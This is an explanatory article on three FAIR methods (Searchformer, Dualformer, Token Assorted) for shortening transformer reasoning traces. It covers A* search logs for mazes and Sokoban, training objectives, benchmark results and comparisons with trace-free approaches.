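# Searchformer, Dualformer and Token Assorted: FAIR's work on shortening reasoning traces

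## What a reasoning trace is, and why a FAIR group tried to shorten it

Searchformer, Dualformer and Token Assorted are three methods for training transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to solve problems that take many steps. Researchers at FAIR, Meta's laboratory for fundamental AI research, published them between February 2024 and February 2025. All three shorten reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Writing a trace usually makes the answer more accurate, but it also takes more time and computation. Searchformer retrains a model on its own shortest correct answers. Dualformer deletes parts of the traces at random during training. Token Assorted replaces the first steps of a trace with codes that people can't read.

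### Tokens and next-token prediction

Before a transformer processes text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each one a number. In an ordinary language model, a token is a word or a piece of a word. *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Searchformer, instead used a small artificial language made up of a few keywords and the coordinates of cells in a grid. In this language, a short path through a 3×3 maze takes twelve tokens: plan 0 2 plan 0 1 plan 0 0 plan 1 0.

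The model learns to do one thing, which is to predict the next token from all the tokens before it. For a prompt $x$ (the maze) and the first $i$ tokens of an answer $y$, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ so that the token that really comes next in the example gets a higher probability. In the Searchformer work the loss on a single example, meaning the penalty for poor predictions, is

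$$\ell(x,y) = \frac{-1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i+1}\mid y_1,\dots,y_i,\,x\right)$$

where $n$ is the length of the answer in tokens. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the examples. The division by $n-1$ keeps long answers from swamping short ones: a token in a 1,000-token answer counts about a tenth as much as a token in a 100-token answer.

To answer a prompt, the model starts with a special start token and computes the probabilities for the next token. A program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer sequence, repeating this until it draws an end token. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can lead to different answers on different runs.

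During training, the network can process every position in the answer at once, because the whole correct answer already exists. In use, it is slower because it has to generate each token before starting the next. An answer of 1,500 tokens takes 1,500 passes through the part of the network that generates output.

### Why written steps help, and what they cost

Chain of thought is the common name for the intermediate steps a language model writes out in words. The phrase spread after 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues showed that worked examples in the prompt could get large models to reason step by step.

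Writing a trace helps partly because a transformer has a fixed number of layers (the smallest Searchformer has six in the part that reads the prompt and six in the part that writes the output). A model that answers at once has to work out the first move of the shortest path through a maze within that fixed amount of computation. If it writes a trace first, the result of one pass through the layers becomes an input to the next, and a harder problem can take more passes. In *Token Assorted*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) summarize the theoretical work on this point as showing a gain in the model's "effective depth".

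Lehnert and colleagues also argue that traces help a model learn. A solution-only model, which is trained to give the answer with no trace, has to find direct correlations between a maze and its best path, and many of the correlations in a training set are accidental and don't hold for new mazes. A complete-trace model, which is trained on the full record of a search followed by the answer, learns a long series of small steps, each of which follows from the text before it.

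Writing out reasoning steps can make a model much more accurate, but it doesn't always. Su, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, on mathematics problems with and without written steps. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, the version with steps solved 42.7% and the version without them solved 6.8%. On OlympiadBench, a test of competition problems, the version with steps solved 1.5%, using an average of 1,087 tokens per answer, and the version that answered directly solved 1.3%.

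The computation a trace requires grows faster than its length. Besides needing more passes, a transformer relates each token to all the earlier ones, so doubling the number of tokens roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Training on long traces takes a lot of computation for the same reason. Some of the Sokoban traces that Lehnert and colleagues generated reached almost 100,000 tokens, and the team kept only sequences of up to 10,000 because longer ones did not fit in its processors' memory. For comparison, they cite an average of 600 tokens for the human-preference data that Meta used to fine-tune Llama 2.

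Not all of this length is useful. In *Token Assorted*, Su and colleagues point out that many words in ordinary prose keep the sentences coherent but carry little of the reasoning. The maze traces contain no such filler, but they record every dead end the search explored. It therefore seemed possible to shorten a trace without losing what makes it helpful.

### Mazes, Sokoban and the two measurements

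The group needed problems that a program could generate by the hundreds of thousands and solve optimally. It chose two kinds, and used A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, to produce the traces and answers for both.

In the maze task, the model must find the shortest route from a start cell to a goal cell on a square grid. The maze generator turns between 30% and 50% of the cells into walls, picks the start and goal at random, and keeps the maze only if the shortest route is at least as long as the grid is wide. It also rejects duplicates, so no test maze appears in the training set. *Dualformer* (Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) used grids of 15×15, 20×20, 25×25 and 30×30 cells.

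Sokoban is a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked cells, called docks. The worker cannot pull a box, so one wrong move, such as pushing a box into a corner, may make the puzzle unsolvable. The version here has a 7×7 grid with two boxes, two docks and two extra interior wall cells. Although the grid is small, this problem is harder than the maze because each state combines three positions, one for the worker and one for each box. With at most 47 open cells, there are up to 48,645 ways to place the worker and boxes, while the largest maze has at most about 630 positions.

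In both tasks the final answer is a plan, a sequence of moves or positions. A plan can be optimal (as short as possible), correct but longer than necessary, or invalid, for example because it runs through a wall. Two measurements recur throughout the work:

- **The optimal-of-64 rate** is the share of test tasks for which at least one of 64 sampled answers is an optimal plan. The scoring program looks only at the plans and disregards the traces. If a model produces one optimal path and 63 invalid ones, the task counts as solved. Lehnert and colleagues call this "any-optimal-64"; the Dualformer paper has "1-Optimal-64".
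- **Average trace length** is the mean number of tokens in the trace. In the Dualformer paper it covers all 64 answers to each of 1,000 test tasks. Lehnert and colleagues average only over answers that end in an optimal plan.

Su and colleagues report an optimal-of-64 rate on 30×30 mazes of 93.3% for the complete-trace model and 30.0% for a solution-only model of the same size. On Sokoban the rates are much closer, at 92.9% and 86.8%. But the complete-trace model's traces are long, averaging 495 tokens on the smallest mazes, 1,538 on the largest and 3,600 on Sokoban. Leaving out the trace would lose most of the accuracy on large mazes, so the group looked for something between a complete trace and none.

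### From Searchformer to Token Assorted

Researchers had trained networks on written-out steps before 2024. In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained language models to write the intermediate results of a computation on a "scratchpad" before giving the final one. In 2022, Mengjiao Yang, Dale Schuurmans, Pieter Abbeel and Ofir Nachum proposed procedure cloning, in which a network learns to choose actions by imitating an expert's chain of thought. Lehnert and colleagues say their work differs from procedure cloning in that their model learns the entire search, including failed attempts.

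A third precursor, *Efficient planning in a compact latent action space*, came from within the group. Zhengyao Jiang and colleagues published it in 2022, with Yuandong Tian, a researcher at FAIR, as last author. Their method compressed stretches of behaviour into a small set of learned codes and planned with the codes. Token Assorted used this idea again three years later.

Only Tian, DiJia Su and Qinqing Zheng co-wrote all three papers on traces. Lucas Lehnert led the first, in February 2024. He and his colleagues objected that earlier systems such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, trained a network on the output of a search but didn't use the search's internal steps. They showed that a transformer could learn those steps and then learn to take fewer of them. They also acknowledged the main weakness of their approach, which is that a trace may grow exponentially with the length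 of the plan.

Su led the second paper, in October 2024, with Zheng, Tian and two others who had worked on the first, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and Michael Rabbat. They found Searchformer slow and repetitive. It always wrote a long trace, and the retraining that shortened the trace took a lot of computation, since each round required 3.2 million sampled answers. Without that retraining, the model's 64 answers to a 30×30 maze contained only 7.6 different valid paths on average. The group also noticed that Searchformer, though trained on complete traces, sometimes wrote shorter ones that only sketched the search, so they decided to teach such shortcuts deliberately by leaving things out of the training data.

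Token Assorted, the third paper, followed in February 2025. Su, Tian and Zheng wrote it with Hanlin Zhu and Jiantao Jiao of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yingchen Xu of Meta and University College London. It moved the work from mazes towards ordinary language models and mathematics. It aims to reduce the computation that text traces require in general, and it criticises two earlier attempts to do so, though it does not criticise Dualformer by name. iCoT gradually removes the written steps during training. Coconut, which Su and Tian co-authored, lets a model pass its internal number vectors forward in place of words. Su and colleagues object that both methods need several stages of training and still produce models that are less accurate than those trained on complete traces.

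Searchformer appeared at the first Conference on Language Modeling in 2024. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Dualformer at ICLR 2025, and the CSAuthors page *Yuandong Tian* lists Token Assorted at ICML 2025. Searchformer and Dualformer both link on their first pages to public code in Meta's research account on GitHub, but the first page of Token Assorted has no code link.

In October 2025 Meta cut roughly 600 of the several thousand posts in its AI division, including posts at FAIR and in the product and infrastructure teams, according to Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025). It kept hiring for a newer unit, TBD Lab. By May 2026 Tian had left Meta and co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build self-improving AI and had raised $650 million, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026).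 Tian still discusses readable reasoning, and compared chain of thought with reasoning in hidden codes in an interview the following month, Huxiu's *田渊栋加盟RSI实验室* (2026) ("Yuandong Tian joins the RSI laboratory"). According to the outlet's summary, interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is central to the company's plans for safety and efficiency.

### Two questions for a shorter trace

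Any method that shortens a trace raises the questions of whether the model stays accurate and whether a person or a checking program can still read what remains. The group's experiments test accuracy directly, with the measurements above and with scores on mathematics tests. The optimal-of-64 rate cannot settle the second question because it ignores the trace, so a model could write nonsense before a perfect path without lowering its score.

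This hardly matters in a maze, because anyone can check the path itself. It matters more for problems whose answers are hard to check, where a reader may have little besides the trace to judge them by. Su and colleagues acknowledge in *Token Assorted* that reasoning in opaque codes "may trigger safety concerns". They reply that the network that produces the codes comes with a decoder, which can turn them back into text.

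## Writing a search as text and training a model on it

Searchformer's training data come from A*, a search algorithm that Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. Lehnert and colleagues ran A* on randomly generated mazes and Sokoban puzzles, logged each step of the search as a short sequence of tokens, and trained transformers to write such logs.

### How A* finds a shortest path

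In a maze, A* moves between open cells, up, down, left or right, and each move costs one. For every cell $n$ that it reaches, it keeps two numbers. The cost so far, $g(n)$, is the number of moves from the start along the best route found up to then. The estimated cost to go, $h(n)$, is a guess at the number of moves left. For mazes the guess is the Manhattan distance, which is the number of moves the rest of the route would take if there were no walls:

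$$h(n) = |x_n - x_{\text{goal}}| + |y_n - y_{\text{goal}}|$$

The sum $g(n) + h(n)$ estimates the length of the best route that passes through $n$.

A* also keeps two sets of cells. The frontier holds cells that it has found but not yet explored from, and the closed set holds those it has finished with. The search runs as follows:

1. Put the start cell in the frontier.
2. Move the frontier cell with the lowest sum to the closed set.
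3. If that cell is the goal, stop and read the route backwards from it.
4. Otherwise, look at each open neighbour. If the neighbour is new, or if this route reaches it more cheaply than before, add it to the frontier and note which cell it was reached from.
5. Go back to step 2.

Walls can only lengthen a route, so the Manhattan distance never exceeds the true number of moves left. The first route to reach the goal in step 3 is therefore a shortest one, because every cell still in the frontier has a sum at least as high. But an estimate that is too low can make A* search cells unnecessarily. If a long wall stands between the start and the goal, the cells just in front of it have low estimates, so A* searches them before going around the wall.

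For Sokoban, A* searches over arrangements of the worker and the boxes. Its estimate pairs each box with the closest dock and adds up the Manhattan distances, which leaves out the worker's walking between pushes. In Lehnert and colleagues' example puzzle, the estimate at the start is 3 moves, but the shortest solution takes 12.

### A 3×3 maze, worked in full

The log uses two keywords. A "create" clause records that a cell has joined the frontier, and a "close" clause records that it has moved to the closed set. Each clause has five tokens: the keyword, the two coordinates, the cost so far and the estimated cost to go. A c before each cost distinguishes it from the coordinates.

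The example maze has its start at 0 2 (the top left corner), its goal at 1 0 (the middle of the bottom row) and walls at 1 2 and 2 0. A* can solve it in nine clauses:

| Clause | What happens |
|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | The start enters the frontier, three moves from the goal if no wall intervenes. |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | It is the only cell in the frontier, so A* explores from it. |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | The cell below is open. The cell to the right is a wall. |
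| close 0 1 c1 c2 | Again there is only one candidate. |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | One neighbour lies below. |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | Another lies to the right, also with a sum of 3. |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | The two cells tie, and A* picks this one. |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | The goal enters the frontier. |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | The goal ties with 1 1, A* picks the goal, and the search ends. |

The trace therefore has 45 tokens, and the plan that follows it, `plan 0 2 plan 0 1 plan 0 0 plan 1 0`, has 12.

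The first version of the paper, from February 2024, contains a faulty trace for this maze. The trace adds the wall cell 1 2 to the frontier, leaves out two open cells, and gives the two costs in the opposite order from the paper's Sokoban example.

A Sokoban clause must give the positions of the worker and the boxes, so the opening clause of the printed example has 12 tokens. The full trace for that puzzle has 2,583 tokens, and the plan that follows it has 39.

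Writing out a search like this breaks it into small predictions. To produce the next "close" clause, the model has to find the cells it has created but not closed and pick the one with the lowest sum. To produce a "create" clause, it has to check the prompt for walls and add one to a cost. By the time it starts on the plan, the search has reached the goal, so the model only needs to recover the route from the earlier clauses.

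### Choices in the data and the training

A* needs a rule for breaking ties, and Lehnert and colleagues built two kinds of dataset with different rules. In the deterministic one, A* always examines neighbours in the same order and breaks ties the same way, so each maze has only one correct trace and one correct plan. In the randomised one, A* shuffles the neighbours and breaks ties at random. The search still follows the algorithm and ends in a shortest path, but the length of the trace varies. In the 3×3 maze, the trace can have nine, ten or eleven clauses (45 to 55 tokens), depending on how the two ties are broken.

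A model trained on the randomised data learns to produce traces with this spread of lengths. The step that gave Searchformer its name, retraining a model on its own shortest correct answers, depends on that spread, because if the model always wrote the same trace, there would be no shorter one to select. All the Sokoban data are randomised.

The 10,000-token cap on Sokoban sequences excludes the puzzles on which A* searched longest. Lehnert and colleagues matched the sequence lengths in the test set to those in the training set, so the Sokoban scores apply only to puzzles that A* can solve within the cap.

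Lehnert and colleagues divided each example's loss by its length to emphasise short responses. As a side effect, the plan contributes very little to the loss of a complete-trace model. In the printed Sokoban example, the plan makes up 1.5% of the tokens, and almost all of the training signal comes from imitating the search. A solution-only model's training signal comes entirely from the plan.

The network is an encoder-decoder transformer adapted from T5, a Google language model. The encoder processes the prompt, and the decoder generates the trace and the plan. Every model is trained from random weights, with no ordinary language in its training data. The maze models have 15, 46 or 175 million parameters (adjustable weights) and train for 400,000 steps on batches of 16 sequences, or 64 passes through a dataset of 100,000 mazes. The Sokoban models use batches of 64. The first version of the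 Searchformer paper lists 80,000 training steps for them, but the Dualformer paper lists 800,000.

### What the trace adds in mazes

Lehnert and colleagues trained solution-only and complete-trace models on 50,000, 100,000, 500,000 and one million mazes of 30×30 cells. With 100,000 mazes or fewer, the solution-only models did badly, and making them larger hardly helped. The smallest complete-trace model, with 15 million parameters, beat a solution-only model with 175 million. Among the complete-trace models, size mattered only with the smallest training set. More data improved the solution-only models, but under the strictest scoring the largest of them needed a large training set to match the weakest complete-trace model.

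The gap also depends on the size of the maze. Su and colleagues measured it at four sizes, with 15 million parameters and 100,000 training mazes throughout. These are the optimal-of-64 rates:

| Grid | Solution-only | Complete-trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15×15 | 72.0% | 94.6% |
| 20×20 | 56.3% | 98.3% |
| 25×25 | 39.7% | 95.2% |
| 30×30 | 30.0% | 93.3% |

The complete-trace model's success rate barely falls as the mazes grow, while the solution-only model's falls by more than half. Sampling 64 answers helps the solution-only model little, and less than it helps the complete-trace model, because the solution-only model tends to repeat itself. On the largest mazes, its 64 answers contained on average fewer than two different correct paths. When Su and colleagues required three optimal answers out of 64, the success rate on 30×30 mazes fell from 93.3% to 82.4% for the complete-trace model and from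 30.0% to 26.0% for the solution-only model.

Lehnert and colleagues also ran a much stricter test on the deterministic data. The model gets one attempt, and its answer counts only if every token matches the output of A*. A complete-trace model must match the trace as well as the plan, so it fails if one token among hundreds or thousands is wrong, even if the plan is perfect. They show the results in a chart, and *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues, 2024) lists the percentages for models trained on 100,000 mazes. On 30×30 mazes, the complete-trace model with 175 million parameters got 70.2% exactly right. The solution-only model of the same size, which had to reproduce only the plan, got 19.3%.

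A score of 70.2% implies that the model copies the procedure very reliably. If a typical trace has about 1,500 tokens and errors occur at random, the model makes roughly one mistake in every 4,000 tokens. It evidently learned to carry out A* on mazes it had never seen. The test doesn't show whether the model's plan depends on the trace. That requires separate experiments on whether a visible trace is valid and whether it affects the answer.

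### A smaller gap in Sokoban

The Sokoban results are closer. Lehnert and colleagues trained each model three times on 100,000 puzzles and tested it on the same 200 new puzzles, sampling 64 answers for each. "Optimal" is the optimal-of-64 rate, and "solved" also counts puzzles for which the model found only a longer correct plan. The margins are standard errors.

| Parameters | Model | Solved | Optimal |
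|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million | Solution-only | 90.3 ± 1.0% | 86.8 ± 0.3% |
| 45 million | Complete-trace | 92.5 ± 1.0% | 90.8 ± 1.6% |
| 175 million | Solution-only | 95.7 ± 0.2% | 90.0 ± 0.8% |
| 175 million | Complete-trace | 95.2 ± 0.9% | 93.2 ± 1.0% |
| 757 million | Solution-only | 96.5 ± 0.1% | 92.2 ± 1.2% |

(The text of the paper gives the largest model 747 million parameters.)

The trace raises the rate of optimal (shortest) plans by 4.0 points at 45 million parameters and 3.2 points at 175 million, each roughly two and a half times the combined standard error. With only three training runs per model, this is moderate evidence of a small benefit. The trace makes no clear difference to how often the 175-million-parameter model finds a working plan.

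A larger network can make up for the missing trace here. The solution-only model with 175 million parameters does about as well as the complete-trace model with 45 million, and the largest solution-only model, at 92.2%, is within the margin of error of the best complete-trace model. In the mazes, by contrast, extra parameters barely helped solution-only models. The table doesn't account for the thousands of extra tokens a complete-trace model generates for every answer, so it doesn't show which option takes less compute.

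The optimal-of-64 rate overstates how dependable the Sokoban models are on a single try. Of the answers sampled from the 45-million-parameter complete-trace model, 56.3% ended in an optimal plan, 2.2% ended in a correct but longer one, and 41.5% contained no correct plan. When a plan was correct but longer than optimal, the model's trace was usually much longer than A*'s trace for the same puzzle, which Lehnert and colleagues take as a sign that the model was struggling.

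### Solving the same mazes without a trace

Lehnert and colleagues blame the poor results of solution-only models on the lack of intermediate steps in the training data. Another FAIR team, Nolte and colleagues, tested a different explanation in December 2024. The team, which included Searchformer co-author Michael Rabbat, kept the solution-only data and changed the training objective.

They started from a weakness in next-token training. During training, the network is given the correct path up to each point and predicts only the next step. Once the path has entered a corridor, the next step is usually obvious from the last one, so the network can get most tokens right without computing where the path leads. Choosing which way to go at the start is harder, but it contributes little to the loss. When the network has to write a path on its own, it gets that choice wrong and then follows the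 corridor to the wrong place. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan had described this shortcut earlier in 2024, using simple graphs.

The alternative objective, MLM-U, hides random parts of the path. For each batch, the training program draws a masking rate $\mu$ between 0 and 1, hides each path token with that probability, and trains the network to predict the hidden tokens from the maze and whatever remains of the path:

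$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim U(0,1)}\left[\log p_\theta\left(\text{hidden path tokens}\mid \text{maze, visible path tokens}\right)\right]$$

When $\mu$ is small, the network fills in short gaps, but when $\mu$ is close to 1, it has to predict, for example, the cell twenty steps along the route from little more than the maze. It often can't use the previous step to work out the next one. After training, the model writes its path one token at a time from left to right, always picking the most probable token.

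Nolte and colleagues trained a model with 8 million parameters on 100,000 mazes from Searchformer's deterministic dataset. They took the other scores from Lehnert and colleagues:

| Model | Trace | 10×10 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, 15 million | No | 93.6% | 39.0% | 13.3% |
| Next-token, 175 million | No | 94.9% | 53.5% | 19.3% |
| Next-token, 175 million | Yes | 98.5% | 90.4% | 70.2% |
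| MLM-U, 8 million | No | 98.5% | 95.2% | 85.5% |

A model about a twentieth the size of the complete-trace model, trained without any traces, outscored it on the larger mazes. This seriously weakens the claim that a transformer needs the search steps to learn the task, but the last two rows are not directly comparable.

One is that the models were scored differently. The complete-trace model had to reproduce the entire trace as well as the plan, while the MLM-U model had to reproduce only the plan, so some of the complete-trace model's failures may have ended in the right path. The MLM-U model was also penalized for paths that were as short as the one in the dataset but different from it, and Nolte and colleagues found such cases among its errors.

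The MLM-U model also made more passes through its training mazes, up to 3,000 against about 64 for the Searchformer models. It has few parameters but is deep, with 40 layers in total, while the complete-trace model has 18. The extra layers give it more steps of computation per token, and a written trace is also supposed to add computation steps. It would take a comparison at equal compute to say which method uses compute more efficiently.

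A second experiment in the same paper avoids most of these problems. Nolte and colleagues generated a different kind of maze, with only one route from start to goal that doesn't double back, and trained models with both objectives themselves. Both models had 8 million parameters and 40 layers, trained on the same 100,000 mazes for up to 3,000 passes, and had to produce only the path. On 20×20 mazes, the next-token model solved 20.6% and the MLM-U model solved all of them. On 30×30 mazes, the scores were 18.8% and 93.8%. The next-token model kept improving on its training mazes while its score on new ones levelled off, so more training would not have helped. The two models had different architectures, but Nolte and colleagues had tried the next-token objective with both and kept the better one.

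Much of the failure of solution-only models therefore comes from the way they were trained. Lehnert and colleagues compared next-token training with and without traces. In mazes, traces gave a large and well-supported benefit, but the solution-only model was a weak baseline. A trace may help for much the same reason that masking does, because the network no longer has to produce the difficult first move from nothing. Nolte and colleagues also note that both methods change what the network has to predict during training.

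Why masking works is less clear. Nolte and colleagues credit multi-step prediction in their paper's title, but one of their tests is evidence against the simplest version of that idea. When they hid everything after a random point in the path, so that the network always predicted forwards from a known beginning, it solved fewer than 4% of 10×10 mazes. The network appears to need to see scattered pieces of the path, including pieces from further along.

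The method also has practical weaknesses. On the 30×30 single-route mazes, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 40% when the network stored position information with 16 bits of precision instead of 32. A model trained on 20×20 mazes solved no 10×10 mazes until the researchers placed each small maze in the corner of a large one, and then it solved all of them. Masked training also takes longer per pass than next-token training. On 5×5 mazes, 2,000 passes took 17.7 hours instead of 13.7, which is 29% more, although the paper puts the overhead at 7%. With a 29% overhead, the twofold saving in training time that the paper reports for those mazes falls to about 1.7-fold.

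### Other models that leave no trace

Later work supports the view that next-token training on solutions alone is an unusually poor way to learn such puzzles. *Loopholing All the Way* (Deschenaux, Ilieva and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of model on Sudoku, all trained without written steps. On puzzles with 40 of the 81 digits given, the best next-token result was 14.6%, while a masked diffusion model, which also learns by filling in hidden tokens, reached 92.0%. With 30 digits given, the scores were 1.0% and 30.2%. Part of the diffusion model's advantage may come from being able to fill in the easy cells first when it writes its answer.

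A separate line of research keeps the extra computation but does it inside the network. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a recurrent model with 27 million parameters that applies the same layers repeatedly to an internal state before it answers. They trained it on 1,000 mazes of 30×30 cells, made with Searchformer's generator but filtered so that every shortest path was longer than 110 steps. The model learned to find shortest paths without traces, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer of the same size, trained on the same examples, failed entirely. Researchers were still developing such models in October 2026, when Park and Rusch (2026) tested them on mazes, among other tasks, in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*.

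Wang and colleagues also cite Searchformer's solution-only model as evidence that the task is hard, writing that it stayed below 20% even with 175 million parameters, a million training examples and 64 attempts per maze. This is hard to reconcile with the original results. The 19.3% score belongs to a model trained on 100,000 mazes and judged by exact match on a single answer, and Lehnert and colleagues report that solution-only models learn the task when the training set is large and varied enough.

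The recurrent model's success fits the idea that hard mazes take more computation than a few layers provide, but it shows that the computation need not be written down. Mazes may also take less computation than a trace suggests. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that when the model solves a maze, it nearly always has the solution in the very early rounds of its computation, and suggested that mazes may be intrinsically easier than Sudoku. A* examines and logs one cell at a time, which is how a trace reaches 1,500 tokens. A neural network can update its information about every cell at once, so it may need far fewer steps to find the same path. Sokoban offers less scope for this saving, because its thousands of possible arrangements don't correspond to cells in the prompt. None of these trace-free studies tested Sokoban.

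## Retraining a model on its own shortest correct answers

Lehnert and colleagues shortened the written search with a procedure they call search dynamics bootstrapping, whereas trace-free methods remove the search altogether. They applied the procedure to their smallest Sokoban model, which has 45 million parameters.

### Sampling, selecting and fine-tuning

The procedure starts with a complete-trace model that has finished its training on 100,000 puzzles. Each round runs as follows:

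1. For every training puzzle, sample 32 answers from the model, each with a trace and a plan.
2. Throw out every answer whose plan is not optimal. A* has already solved the puzzle, so its plan gives the optimal length.
3. Find the shortest remaining answer, counted in tokens. If it is shorter than A*'s original sequence for the puzzle, put it in a new dataset. Otherwise put the original sequence there.
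4. Train the model for another 10,000 steps on the new dataset.

Lehnert and colleagues ran three rounds, each time sampling from the previous round's model. They did not use the test puzzles in any round.

To illustrate the selection rule with invented numbers, suppose A*'s original sequence for a puzzle has 2,400 tokens and the model generates five answers instead of 32.

| Answer | Plan | Tokens | Outcome |
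|---|---|---|---|
| A | Optimal | 2,650 | Longer than the original |
| B | Optimal | 2,150 | Short enough, but D is shorter |
| C | Correct, two moves too long | 1,300 | Thrown out |
| D | Optimal | 1,900 | Goes into the new dataset |
| E | Pushes a box through a wall | 700 | Thrown out |

All optimal plans for a puzzle have the same number of moves, so the 500 tokens that D saves come entirely from the trace. If B and D had failed too, the original 2,400-token sequence would have stayed in the dataset. This fallback keeps hard puzzles in the training data even when the model can't solve them. Without it, the dataset would shift towards easy puzzles, which already have short traces.

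### How a trace can become shorter than A*'s

Step 3 can find shorter answers because the model learned from randomised A* data and so writes traces of varying length. A* breaks ties at random, but a model retrained on the traces with lucky tie-breaks may choose better, if a puzzle's layout tends to indicate which of two tied states leads to the goal. The next round samples from this retrained model, whose traces are already shorter, and can find even shorter ones.

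Tie-breaking can only reduce the number of states A* examines by a limited amount. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (Opedal, Re and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical result that A* examines the fewest states of any algorithm with the same estimate of the cost to go, if that estimate never falls by more than the cost of a move. The Sokoban estimate meets this condition because a move shifts at most one box by one cell.

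A trace that is much shorter than A*'s therefore needs another explanation. The network may have learned a better estimate than the Manhattan distance, so that it recognises dead ends without searching them. Lehnert and colleagues favour this explanation, writing that fine-tuning can discover more efficient heuristics. The network may also be skipping work that A* does to guarantee an optimal plan, since Searchformer offers no such guarantee. Or it may leave steps out of the log. Trace length doesn't show which explanation is right, and the selection rule doesn't check the steps in a trace, so it can select one that breaks A*'s rules.

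### Accuracy over three rounds

Lehnert and colleagues tested each round on the same 200 new puzzles as their other Sokoban models. The margins are again standard errors.

| Model | Optimal-of-64 rate | Solved | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-trace | 90.8 ± 1.6% | 92.5 ± 1.0% | 0.919 ± 0.019 |
| Round 1 | 93.5 ± 1.0% | 95.5 ± 1.0% | 1.062 ± 0.015 |
| Round 2 | 93.4 ± 0.6% | 96.0 ± 0.5% | 1.181 ± 0.012 |
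| Round 3 | 93.7 ± 1.6% | 95.5 ± 0.8% | 1.343 ± 0.067 |

The length ratio compares the length of A*'s traces with that of the model's, so a higher value means the model's traces are shorter. It rises in every round by much more than the margins of error. The optimal-of-64 rate rises by 2.9 points in total, only about 1.3 times the combined standard error, and nearly all of that rise comes in the first round. These figures are better evidence that shortening the traces did not harm accuracy than that it improved it.

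The Dualformer paper has stronger evidence of a benefit. Su and colleagues tested the same three rounds on 1,000 puzzles, with 64 answers each:

| Model | Average trace length, all answers | At least 1 optimal | At least 3 optimal | Different correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-trace | 3,600 | 92.9% | 84.4% | 2.91 |
| Round 1 | 3,785 | 94.4% | 91.2% | 2.19 |
| Round 2 | 3,507 | 94.9% | 91.5% | 2.27 |
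| Round 3 | 3,283 | 94.5% | 91.4% | 2.48 |

Retraining made the model more consistent, raising the share of puzzles with at least three optimal answers by about seven percentage points, but it also left fewer different correct plans per puzzle. Both changes are to be expected when a model trains on its own selected answers. Shorter traces can't have caused the gain in consistency, because it came in the first round, when the average trace was longer than before. The gain may come from training on the model's own correct answers, or partly from the 10,000 extra steps. Training for the same number of extra steps on the original traces would help separate the two.

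### Why the reported savings differ

The paper's main statistic is that Searchformer's traces are 26.8% shorter than A*'s. After three rounds, the Searchformer traces that ended in an optimal plan averaged 3,094 tokens, against 4,222 for A*.

Su and colleagues averaged over all answers and compared Searchformer with the complete-trace model instead of A*. They found that traces grew by 5.1% in the first round but ended 8.8% shorter than at the start. Their final length is close to the one Lehnert and colleagues reported (3,283 tokens against 3,094), but their starting length is lower (3,600 against 4,222). Replacing A* with the complete-trace model does not explain this gap, because Lehnert and colleagues found that both produce traces of about the same average length when the plan is optimal. The different test puzzles and the inclusion of failed answers may both contribute.

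The length ratio is a third measure:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{t_i^{*}}{t_i}$$

Here $t_i^{*}$ is the length of A*'s trace for puzzle $i$, $t_i$ is the length of the shortest trace the model generated for it, and $c_i$ is 1 if the model found an optimal plan and 0 if it didn't. The final value of 1.343 means that A*'s trace is on average 1.343 times as long as the shortest of the model's 64 attempts, not that a typical trace is 34% shorter.

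As printed, the formula also divides by all $n$ test puzzles, so each unsolved puzzle lowers the ratio. This would explain why the complete-trace model scores only 0.919 although its traces match A*'s in length. Dividing 0.919 by the model's success rate of 90.8% gives 1.01. The same correction raises Searchformer's final ratio to about 1.43, which corresponds to a shortest trace roughly 30% shorter than A*'s.

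The shortest of many samples can be much shorter than a model's usual answer. *ExpThink* (2026) tracked both lengths during about 55 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The average answer shrank from about 8,000 tokens to 6,300, while the shortest correct answer found so far for each problem shrank from about 5,500 to 1,000. Part of the second drop is automatic, because the shortest length found so far can never rise as samples accumulate.

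An early workshop abstract by Lehnert and colleagues gives another figure, "up to 12.7% fewer search steps" than A*, with 93.5% of puzzles solved. It omits the number of rounds and how the team measured length.

The 8.8% from the Dualformer paper is the most relevant figure for a user, who has to run the model without knowing which answers will be optimal. All the figures compare the lengths of two logs, so they don't show that Searchformer runs faster than A*. Each token in the model's log takes a pass through a neural network, while A* needs only a few simple operations per state.

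### Cost and weak spots

Three rounds require 9.6 million sampled answers. Fine-tuning adds only 30,000 steps to the original 800,000. If the training puzzles need traces about as long as the test puzzles do, the sampled answers total about 35 billion tokens. The final model uses 317 fewer tokens per answer on Su and colleagues' measure, so it would have to write about 110 million answers to save as many tokens as the sampling used.

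The method also needs a way to recognise an optimal plan. In Sokoban, this is possible only because A* has already solved every training puzzle. Most problems people would want a language model to solve have no such reference solution, and a program can at best check whether the answer is right.

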